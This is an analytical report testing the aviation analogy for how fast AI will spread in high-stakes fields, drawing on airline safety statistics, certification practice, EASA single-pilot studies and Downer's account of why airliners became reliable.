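# Does aviation's slow path to reliability predict how fast AI will spread where mistakes are costly?

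## What is claimed, and how safe flying became

The aviation analogy treats the safety history of airlines as a guide to how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and spread. Very few people now die on airline flights. Flying was much more dangerous fifty years ago, and the improvement took decades of accidents, investigations and small changes to aircraft, training and procedures. Some people infer that AI will also become dependable slowly, win trust slowly and so spread slowly in medicine, transport, law and other fields where errors do serious harm. Critics reply that airline flying is an exception among technologies, or that most people who build and use AI accept far weaker proof of safety than airlines and their regulators do.

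In this report, a consequential domain is a field where a mistake can cause death, ill health, loss of liberty or large financial losses. Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task over a stated amount of use, so any figure for it depends on how failure is defined and on the unit of use, such as a flight or an hour. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), a study of how regulators assess jetliners and nuclear reactors, calls reliability a "negative" property because engineers who measure it are measuring the absence of failure. Assurance is the evidence of safety that someone demands before allowing or using a system. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, as distinct from its invention.

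### The inference and its owners

In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Airline flying needed decades to become reliable.
2. Public trust in flying followed its reliability.
3. AI in consequential domains needs trust of a similar kind.
4. Therefore AI will spread slowly in those domains, and society will have time to adapt.

The first three steps don't establish how long AI will take to become reliable. The conclusion that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are costly also depends on AI gaining reliability at roughly the pace that aircraft did, which is a separate claim about a different technology.

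The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares AI to aviation. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, the interviewer asked why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world. LeCun answered that it would have been stupid, in 1960, to send the first transatlantic jet across the ocean untested with a thousand people on board. He said that airliners took decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering" to become very safe, and that AI is in the same situation. TIME's editors added a note saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety also led to thousands of passenger deaths.

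LeCun argued that patient engineering can make very capable AI safe, as it made jet engines safe. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, quotes him to similar effect. He expects safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement", and he grants that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but denies that they could wipe out humanity. He therefore supplies the first step of the argument and at least a loose version of the missing premise about pace, but he draws no conclusion about how many hospitals or courts would be using AI by a given year.

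Other writers treat airlines as a model to copy. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) examines whether AI companies can apply airlines' hard-won lessons. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* presents aviation as a possible guide for regulating AI in health care. Such advice is not a forecast, because it would be equally good whether health regulators adopted aviation's methods soon, late or never.

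The best-known forecast of slow diffusion appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, and they think safety already limits how fast it spreads in high-stakes uses. Their evidence is the record of predictive models, self-driving cars and factory electrification. They mention aviation only in passing and do not argue from its path to reliability. They list it among the industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, note that regulators have held AI in aircraft to existing standards, and describe the American drone rules of 2016. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sped up the diffusion of drones by issuing clear rules that removed legal uncertainty, after which registrations rose quickly.

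### Three things a timeline could predict

A timeline for software that reads chest X-rays can refer to reliability, permission or diffusion. The software is reliable once it misses fewer than some stated share of tumours, permitted once a regulator or a hospital lets it report without a radiologist, and widespread once most hospitals use it. These dates can be far apart and come in different orders. Much of the dispute over the aviation analogy comes from confusing them.

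Aviation has run on all three clocks. Reliability improved over half a century, as the figures below show. Regulators give permission one design at a time, through type certification, the approval a design needs before it may carry passengers. By Downer's account, assessing a new jetliner occupies hundreds of highly qualified people for several years and costs millions of dollars. That is slow by software standards, but much shorter than the decades over which reliability improved. Nobody would accept an airliner whose safety would become apparent only later, so the regulator has to decide before the design has carried any passengers, based on a prediction of its reliability. Passenger service demonstrates that reliability only afterwards.

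AI can spread quickly. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation that LeCun and Manyika (2026) published, LeCun recalls how fast companies adopted deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He says that within eighteen months of the first papers on its use for speech recognition, basically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone contained a neural network. Automatic emergency braking reached cars within a few years of the advances in image recognition, and Europe later made it mandatory. LeCun credits it with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions. Mistakes matter much more in emergency braking than in phone speech recognition, but braking is a narrow case. The device steps in at the last moment while a human does the driving, so it may have needed less trust. LeCun's comparison of AI safety to the long history of the jetliner is consistent with this quick adoption,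 because he is talking there about reliability rather than diffusion.

How long a technology takes to become reliable is a separate question from how long it takes to spread. The decades aircraft took to become reliable can therefore support a forecast of slow AI adoption only where AI needs approval before use and approval depends on reliability. A regulator can refuse to approve a medical device, but a patient can ask a chatbot about a rash without going through a regulator. Critics of the analogy can make the opposite mistake of treating a large number of users as evidence that a technology works dependably, when it shows only that the technology has spread.

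### The record of airline safety

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra compiled the standard long-run figures in a 2024 paper for the *Journal of Air Transport Management*. They measure death risk per boarding, which is the chance that a passenger boarding a randomly chosen airline flight will die in an accident or a deliberate attack. The table shows their worldwide results as reported in MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024), with a last column added for the ratio of each period's figure to the one before.

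| Period | One passenger death per | Gain on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings | 1.7 times |

Flying became about 39 times safer from the first row to the last. The final gain looks smaller than those just before it mainly because the period is half as long. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports that gain as a 42 percent fall in risk. The midpoints of the last two periods are seven and a half years apart, so risk again fell by close to half per decade.

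Barnett describes the trend as a fall in risk of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, risk after *t* years is 0.93^*t* of its starting level. It falls to one half in ln 2 / −ln 0.93, or about 9.6 years, to one tenth in ln 10 / −ln 0.93, or nearly 32 years, and to one hundredth in more than 63 years. The word "decades" in the analogy rests on this arithmetic, since at aviation's pace a technology that is ten times too dangerous for some use needs about thirty years to become acceptable, and one that is twice too dangerous needs about ten.

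Barnett and Reig Torra call the pattern "an aerial version of Moore's Law", as quoted in Ma (2025), *An ‘aerial version of Moore’s Law’ has dramatically improved safety*. Moore's Law is the observation that the computing power of chips doubles roughly every eighteen months. Both trends are exponential, but computing power improves much faster. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of about a hundred, while aviation risk halves. The table does not show which of these speeds AI reliability resembles.

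The death rate shows no sudden drop, so the date when flying "became reliable" depends on the standard chosen. The world average met a standard of one death per million boardings by the 1988–1997 period, but did not meet one of one per ten million until 2018–2022. The first step of the argument, that airline flying needed decades to become reliable, is therefore true for a demanding standard and shaky for a lenient one. People who apply the argument to AI seldom have a natural standard to use. For a diagnostic system, the obvious candidate is the error rate of the doctors it would assist or replace, which may be far easier to match than an airline's.

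Risk also varies widely around the world average. MIT's release sorts countries into three tiers by safety record. In the two safer tiers, which include the United States, most of Europe, China, India and Brazil, the risk in 2018–2022 was about one death per 80 million boardings. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times that of the top tier, or roughly one per 2.2 million. According to an MIT News article on his work, Barnett said that the higher-risk countries now have basically the risk that the safest ones had forty or fifty years ago. People still fly in those countries, so regular airline service evidently does not depend on matching the reliability of the safest countries.

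Aviation's safety record also depends on which deaths are counted. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 aboard aircraft led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, but they exclude these deaths from the trend. Accidents killed 153 passengers in the two safer tiers in all of 2018–2022. Excluding infections is reasonable for measuring how well airlines avoid crashes. Anyone who wants a comparable figure for AI must also decide what to count, and it is often much less clear which harms should be attributed to the system.

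The measure also has quirks. In *World Airline Safety*, a set of lecture slides, Barnett (2019) considers a Boeing 737 that hits a mountain and kills everyone aboard. The crash has the same implications for safety whether the aircraft was full or one-third full, yet a simple ratio of passengers killed to passengers carried counts the full aircraft three times as much. Major accidents are now so rare that the number of people aboard can move a whole year's result. According to MIT News, 12 people died in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018, and Barnett advises looking at a decade at a time. He mentions collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and investigators as likely contributors to the trend, but he offers no causal account, and the figures do not separate their effects. AI may come to have some of these and lack others.

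The newest figures fit the long trend, with some noise. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA 2026). Eight of them were fatal and killed 394 people on board, compared with seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. More than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths came from two disasters, the loss of Air India flight 171 and the collision of PSA Airlines flight 5342 with an Army helicopter near Washington. Five-year averages are steadier, and they improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The number of flights per fatal accident therefore rose 1.6 times between midpoints nine years apart. That is somewhat slower than a doubling per decade, though this rate is based on accidents, while Barnett and Reig Torra count deaths.

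The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reports different totals. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *There were fewer air accidents, but the number of deaths rose* (2026) gives ICAO's 2025 results as 85 accidents, 38 million flights and 387 deaths, and says the rate of fatal crashes fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. IATA's eight fatal accidents work out at 0.21 per million. Definitions probably explain much of the difference. IATA, for example, leaves out aircraft below 5,700 kilograms and sets a minimum cost for damage. Whether flying became safer in 2025 depends on whose count one uses, and a single year's figures would not be enough to tell anyway. No comparable total for 2026 is due until the year is over. TTR Weekly's *IATA outlines safety priorities* (2026) reports that in October IATA was still pointing to the improvement over ten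 years.

The death rate can be low even when there are warning signs. Ma reports that after the Washington collision, the safety specialist Anthony Brickhouse told broadcasters he was saddened but not shocked, since American airports had seen several close calls in the preceding two to three years. None of those close calls killed anyone, so they did not raise the death rate. Deaths reveal problems with reliability late, and they provide less data as flying gets safer.

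At a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, a person who flew every day would wait an average of 25,214 years for a fatal accident. The MIT Jameel Clinic mistakenly describes this as the time needed to have a 100 percent chance of one. The chance of at least one fatal accident over that period is about 63 percent, and it would never quite reach 100 percent however long the person kept flying.

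### The one-in-a-billion target

Writers on AI safety who invoke aviation often have in mind a much smaller number than any in the table: the certification target of about one failure per billion flight hours, for failures that could destroy an aircraft. According to Downer, the requirement is usually that manufacturers show a critical sub-system has a mean time to failure of at least a billion hours. The target therefore applies to particular systems, such as those the aircraft cannot fly without, rather than to how often airliners may crash.

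No one can verify such a number by direct testing. A single test unit would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years, and a thousand units side by side would still need over a century. Manufacturers instead rely on redundancy, meaning spare elements that can take over when one fails, and regulators include it in their calculations. If two identical elements each have a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that period is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. Three independent elements that each fail once in a thousand hours, a rate that a laboratory can test, would all fail within the same hour about once in a billion hours.

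The calculation's weakness is its assumption that elements fail independently. Two elements may share a flaw, or the failure of one may damage the other, and then the multiplication gives far too optimistic an answer. Downer doubts that such tests and calculations could establish this reliability by themselves, and he has another explanation for why airliners achieve it.

Even if every critical system met the target exactly, the aircraft as a whole would not. With a hundred such systems, each failing once per billion hours, one would fail about every ten million hours. IATA's rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about one per 11 million flight hours, assuming two-hour flights, or roughly ninety times as often as once in a billion. The target for sub-systems does not cover crews, weather, maintenance, other aircraft or the ground, which all contribute to accidents. The most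 common accidents of 2025, most of them not fatal, were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of the year's accidents, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal.

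## The case that AI will move at aviation's pace

The most developed argument for slow diffusion is about how AI products improve, and it does not depend on aviation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use those methods and from people and firms adopting those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects on society depend on products and adoption, which have their own speed limits. Aviation is a test of the argument because manufacturers and regulators have spent decades deciding how much of a pilot's job to automate.

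### How safety slows improvement

Applications improve through use. Developers release a version, users run into its errors, and the developers learn from them to build a better version that can handle more cases or harder ones. Where errors harm nobody, this loop can run as fast as computers allow. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human in a few hours.

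Where an error can injure someone, developers cannot go straight from a small trial to general use. Each trial has to show that the system is safe enough for the next, which can be only somewhat larger. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car, whose development followed much the same loop as AlphaZero's but took more than two decades. They call the result a capability-reliability gap, the difference between what an AI system can do at its best and what it does dependably.

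Better models might not speed up AI's spread much if overseers limit how fast its use can grow. Suppose an AI system for hospitals starts with 1,000 patients, and its overseers let each round of use be at most twice as large as the last. Reaching a million patients takes ten doublings. If each round takes a year to run and review, that takes ten years, even if much better models are released in the meantime. It would take five years if each round could be five times as large as the last, or two and a half years if use still doubled but each round took three months.

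The argument therefore holds only if the size and length of each round depend on safety rules and institutions, and hardly at all on the quality of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". That seems too strong, because overseers who saw a new model make a tenth as many errors might reasonably allow larger rounds, although they would still want to watch it in ordinary use before trusting the improvement.

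Software is easier to correct than aircraft because a developer can send a fix to every user at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that privacy concerns keep hospitals and firms from sharing data with AI companies, so each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to go through its own feedback loop. Their reply is more convincing for how a hospital ward handles alerts than for reading chest X-rays, a skill that should carry over between hospitals with less relearning.

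They also think AI's spread is limited by how quickly people and organisations adapt, which has little to do with safety. Electric dynamos hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If this limit is as strong as they think, even reliable AI would spread slowly through hospitals and courts.

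### Old statistics and a failed sepsis alarm

Their evidence that safety already slows AI comes mostly from decisions about individuals. In earlier work they listed about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict someone's behaviour or future, such as criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment, and to decide how to treat that person. These applications have multiplied, but most use decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression, which combines a few factors that an analyst picked by hand. Random forests, which pool the results of many decision trees, are rare, and none of the applications use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

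Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and they name safety as a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will encounter. However, the survey is better evidence for the lag than for its cause. An agency may keep using regression because it has little data, because a court expects an explanation, or because newer methods predict no better. The survey also covers only formal predictions about individuals, so it doesn't show how much a doctor or a lawyer relies on a chatbot.

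The best evidence for their explanation comes from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the hospital records company Epic, seemed highly accurate in the company's internal validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

The cause was an error in the training data, which included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. A physician who prescribes them already suspects the disease, so the model was partly predicting sepsis from the physician's own suspicion. Internal tests did not expose the error because they used old records that also contained the prescriptions. On the ward, a warning is useful only before the physician acts, when there is no prescription for the model to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors are hard to catch in complex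 models that use many inputs, though they expect auditing to improve.

The sepsis case shows why a regulator might distrust a developer's own tests. An airline cannot put a new aircraft into service on the manufacturer's assurance alone, but hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its poor performance was discovered. The case therefore also counts against the claim that safety concerns slow the spread of AI.

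Narayanan and Kapoor predict from this evidence that slow diffusion will "continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". They expect regulation to enforce the slow pace, citing American supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. They concede that the reasons for the lag need more empirical study, and that some credible critics find the existing rules too onerous.

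"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society "can and must" regulate new high-consequence uses as they arise. Its example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock-market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators responded by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading, but automated trading had already spread by then. The example supports a forecast that regulation will eventually arrive more than it supports a forecast that regulation will arrive in time to slow adoption.

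### Why airliners still have two pilots

Autopilots are more than a century old. In the 1950s, a cockpit held a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Technology has since replaced the last three. The next reduction, from two pilots to one, has proved much harder. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review whether it was feasible. Airbus said the necessary technology would be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025, and it set up a project with the airline Cathay Pacific that aimed to have smaller crews on long-haul flights by the same year.

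In 2025, European rules still required two pilots on every jet in commercial air transport, and on any other commercial transport aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under a modest version of the manufacturers' plan, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise for two to two and a half hours at a time while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. That June, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study done for EASA, assessed whether this would be as safe as two pilots flying together throughout.

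The researchers first described how a two-pilot crew handles situations including engine failure, a fuel leak, bad weather and loss of cabin pressure. They then worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published studies, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in simulators of the Airbus A320 and A350.

Several problems remained unsolved. The solo pilot might fall ill or asleep. In a 1971 simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects the same range of problems as well as a copilot does. A copilot may notice sweating, closing eyes or an odd answer to a question, while a monitor that checks for strange control inputs is of little use during cruise, when no inputs are needed. Cabin crew could check on the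 pilot every fifteen minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Grogginess after sleep can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes, so the procedure would keep a newly woken second pilot away from the controls and out of decisions for a fixed time. Most participants in the experiments on system failures had difficulty following that procedure. In a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, recognise the danger and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

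The solo pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator scenario, the pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are another obstacle, because the average healthy pilot goes a little over two hours between visits, about the length of the solo period.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for solo cruise flight. This is weaker than a finding of danger, because missing evidence counts against a new arrangement when the test is equal safety. Manufacturers had disclosed few details of the equipment they planned to install, so the researchers could not judge how well it would work. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period,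 although the resting pilot was already awake in the cockpit when the fire began. Existing rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

A companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considered having a single pilot for the whole flight. It points out that if that pilot collapses, the aircraft has to choose an airport, navigate there and land by itself. An airliner that can safely carry only one pilot must therefore be almost able to fly without a pilot.

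American records from 1980 to 1989 show the value of the second pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 incapacitations, and each time the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were in single-pilot operations. Complete medical incapacitation is very rare, at no more than about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, but milder trouble may be far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much the second pilot catches.

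EASA accepted that smaller crews could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two pilots, at least with current cockpits. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency now looks to a future "smart cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and lighten its workload. The new equipment must first be shown to improve safety on normal flights with two pilots. This is very close to the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because experience with the equipment has to build up where a second pilot can cover for its mistakes before an airline may rely on it alone. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030.

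More recently, regulators have acted both to speed up approvals and to withdraw them. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) describes an agreement between the two regulators to introduce automated flight-deck technology faster. In September 2026, however, the FAA announced that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. According to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the agency found widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions, including falsified records. It also found that, among Citations flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of those certified under small-aircraft rules. Because that figure compares types of aircraft, it is poor evidence of whether a second pilot improves safety.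 The decision does show that a regulator can withdraw permission years after granting it.

### How regulators propose to certify machine learning

The equipment that might replace a second pilot will probably use machine learning, which does not fit the usual process for approving aircraft software. Engineers normally break down what a program must do into detailed requirements and check the code against them. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes a requirement for each thing it learns. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software-assurance practices do not account for this kind of learning.

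EASA wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished system. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant selected and labelled its data, and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The applicant should also show that the model works on cases outside its training data and on disturbed inputs, and explain how it will detect declining performance in service. Such questions could expose faults like the one in Epic's training set, which included prescriptions written after the diagnosis. EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected of aviation.

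EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) places first the functions that leave a human in charge. The table shows the sequence, with dates for large commercial aircraft and air traffic control.

| Stage | Role of the AI | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Assists a human who makes the decisions | 2025 |
| Level 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically, under human oversight | About 2035 |
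| Level 3 | Runs operations with little or no human intervention | Between 2035 and 2050 |
| Autonomy | Can change its own goal or field of use without outside control | After 2050 |

Help for a pilot flying alone belongs to Level 2, so EASA expected the technology for smaller crews around 2035. It called this date a prediction based on the industry's own forecasts, not a target. The industry's earlier forecasts had been too optimistic, as the 2025 goal for long-haul crews shows. But the estimate for autonomy reflected the state of AI in 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. EASA (2024) repeated the dates for Level 2 and autonomy, while the 2026 paper describes the levels without giving dates. The 2050 date is a forecast and does not measure how long certification takes.

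The rules themselves have taken years. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and planned to complete its policy by 2028. It planned to consult on Level 3 guidance in 2025 but released the draft for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Its first proposed regulations, published in November 2025, cover only Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they apply to systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, and EASA will extend them to generative AI later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. The framework also allows controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

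The FAA's AI safety roadmap, released in August 2024, also calls for proceeding incrementally, and for using existing regulation as far as possible (FAA, 2024). It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) quotes the agency's concern that a learning system "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". Such a system might need constant monitoring or repeated certification.

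A fixed model is easier to certify, but it cannot improve between versions. To release a better version, the manufacturer has to collect data from the model's use, retrain it and then satisfy the regulator that the change is safe. This approval step makes each round of improvement take longer.

Strict safety standards can also change which methods companies choose. EASA's roadmap reports that aviation's standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules that people have written down. Narayanan and Kapoor's survey found a similar preference for old statistical methods, and here the regulator itself names safety as the cause. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association likewise calls "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

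### What other fields would have to demand

AI will spread through medicine, law or finance at aviation's pace only if those fields demand comparable proof. In aviation, the applicant must show before use that a new system is as safe as current practice, which already works extremely well. A hospital could sensibly approve an AI system on much weaker evidence if it compares the system with its own doctors, or with a wait of several weeks for a specialist.

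Aviation rules are looser for small aircraft, which may fly commercially with one pilot, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. By that reasoning, regulators might also accept lower standards for AI in fields where each error harms one patient or client. Supporters of the slow forecast can answer that thousands of hospitals may use the same model, so a single flaw could hurt more people than a crash. That would slow AI's spread only if regulators counted the combined harm from such a flaw.

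They would also have to control how far people rely on a system after they start using it. EASA's 2026 paper allows that a tool may not need its own qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. A law firm could introduce a drafting system on the same basis, with a lawyer checking every citation. As the system came to seem dependable, the lawyers might check less, and they wouldn't need a regulator's approval. An airline would still need EASA's permission to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise, even if its pilots had come to trust the autopilot.

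## The case that airline flying is an exception

Hospitals and courts could copy aviation's rules and still not get aviation's safety record. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that airliners became reliable in a way that few other technologies can copy. If he is right, the patient engineering that LeCun expects might never make AI as dependable as an airliner. That would slow the spread of AI only where people insist on that level of reliability.

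### What tests and calculations miss

The one-in-a-billion target for critical aircraft systems began as a compromise. According to a column on self-driving cars in Communications of the ACM, NASA was researching fly-by-wire controls in the 1970s, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. The FAA first proposed that such a system should be as reliable as the wings, meaning it should never fail, but engineers could not design to that requirement. In May 1974, the FAA told NASA in a one-page memo that it had accepted calculations predicting the one-in-a-billion rate.

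Downer argues that no such calculation deserves trust on its own. A test is a good guide to ordinary use only if it resembles ordinary use in every way that matters, and nobody can list all of those ways. To test whether an engine can withstand a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Calculations that rely on spare engines have a similar weakness, because a flock may hit two engines at once.

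These doubts matter little for a machine that is allowed to fail occasionally, but they grow with the reliability required. Downer calls this difficulty a "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that works 99.99 percent of the time, or fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate whatever is likely to happen in 10,000 hours. For 99.999 percent, they have to anticipate what happens once in 100,000 hours. Reaching a billion hours requires four more steps, and at each one engineers have to anticipate circumstances ten times rarer.

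Practical engineers can reply, as Edward Constant did in 1999, that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most machines. But claiming that a system will almost never fail requires near certainty about it, and even small doubts about the tests undermine that claim.

By this reasoning, flaws that the tests missed should make new airliners crash more often than regulators predict, but Downer finds that most modern airliners have not. Their service records eventually become long enough to check the predictions, because manufacturers sell thousands of near-identical aircraft and airlines often fly them for more than 20 hours a day. The paradox in the title of Downer's 2017 paper is that the predictions are accurate although the method behind them should not work.

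### How airliners became reliable anyway

Downer argues that the FAA relies on tests much less than its paperwork suggests. When a manufacturer proposes a new airliner, the regulator looks at how earlier models have performed, concludes that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. Armies judge rifles in much the same way, by their past failure rates.

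This only works if new airliners closely resemble older ones. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to change a proven design "design stability". Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials promised to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers put them into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airliners still look alike, although other shapes might be cheaper to fly. Manufacturers also study failures and correct the design, sometimes after years of searching the ocean floor for wreckage. Downer calls this "recursive practice", a term borrowed from Constant.

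Service experience, the record of how a design has performed in ordinary use, helps predict how a new design will perform only if it resembles the old one. It also loses value when the conditions of use change. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, humidity and changing discipline undermined much of the army's reliability data on its rifles.

Recursive practice requires a lot of service experience, because faults that testers miss tend to show up only in rare circumstances. It also requires stable designs, because the lessons are narrow. For example, investigators may learn how metal fatigues between rivets in one arrangement, given a particular manufacturing flaw and damp, salty air. A manufacturer that abandons that arrangement can no longer use the lesson.

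A stable design keeps its faults as well as its strengths unless someone investigates and corrects the faults. Regulators could still predict its reliability, because they need only good data on how often a similar earlier design failed. An aircraft that had always failed once in 10,000 hours would be very predictable but far too dangerous. Recursive practice makes the next version safer by finding and correcting such faults.

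Downer has to judge which changes are small, so he could be accused of hindsight. He treats the move to composites as a modest step because the military had used them first, but he acknowledges that other researchers found many aviation engineers who consider it radical. If we judge whether a change was small or radical by whether it succeeded, design stability can't explain the outcome. Testing the argument requires an aircraft that was obviously new before anyone knew how safe it would be.

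### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of any ordinary airliner, and that speed determined almost everything about its design. It required unusually shaped wings, which forced the aircraft to land at a steep angle. Landing that way required special landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Friction with the air required heat-resistant alloys and put them under unprecedented strain.

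Concorde crashed once in about 50,000 flights, more than a hundred times IATA's recent rate for all airlines of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. People often remember it as safe because that crash, of Air France flight 4590 in July 2000, was its only serious accident between 1976 and 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered service, so they made few flights. Downer concludes that the regulators were wrong about its safety and should have refused to approve it. He thinks they probably would have refused without the enormous British and French political investment in the project.

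A single crash could have been bad luck. If Concorde had been as safe as the world average for 1988–1997, when one passenger died per 1.3 million boardings, the chance of even one crash that killed everyone aboard would have been at most about 4 percent over 50,000 flights. That favours Downer's reading but doesn't settle it. The design also contributed to the disaster, because Concorde housed its engines in pairs, which the rules forbid in other airliners.

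Downer's second test is nuclear reactors. Their regulators assess new designs much as the FAA claims to assess airliners, by testing parts and calculating how reliable the whole will be. There are far fewer reactors than airliners, but a meltdown is far worse than a crash, so he reckons the two need roughly equal reliability per hour. About 400 reactors were working in 2011. Even if all of them had run since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours, too few to check a claim about reliability over a billion hours.

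Reactors also differ too much for their records to be pooled. They use several physical principles, each type has changed greatly between generations, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as floods and earthquakes. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that the failed designs had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer points out that if an accident at one reactor is no evidence about the others, then neither is a reactor's long record without accidents.

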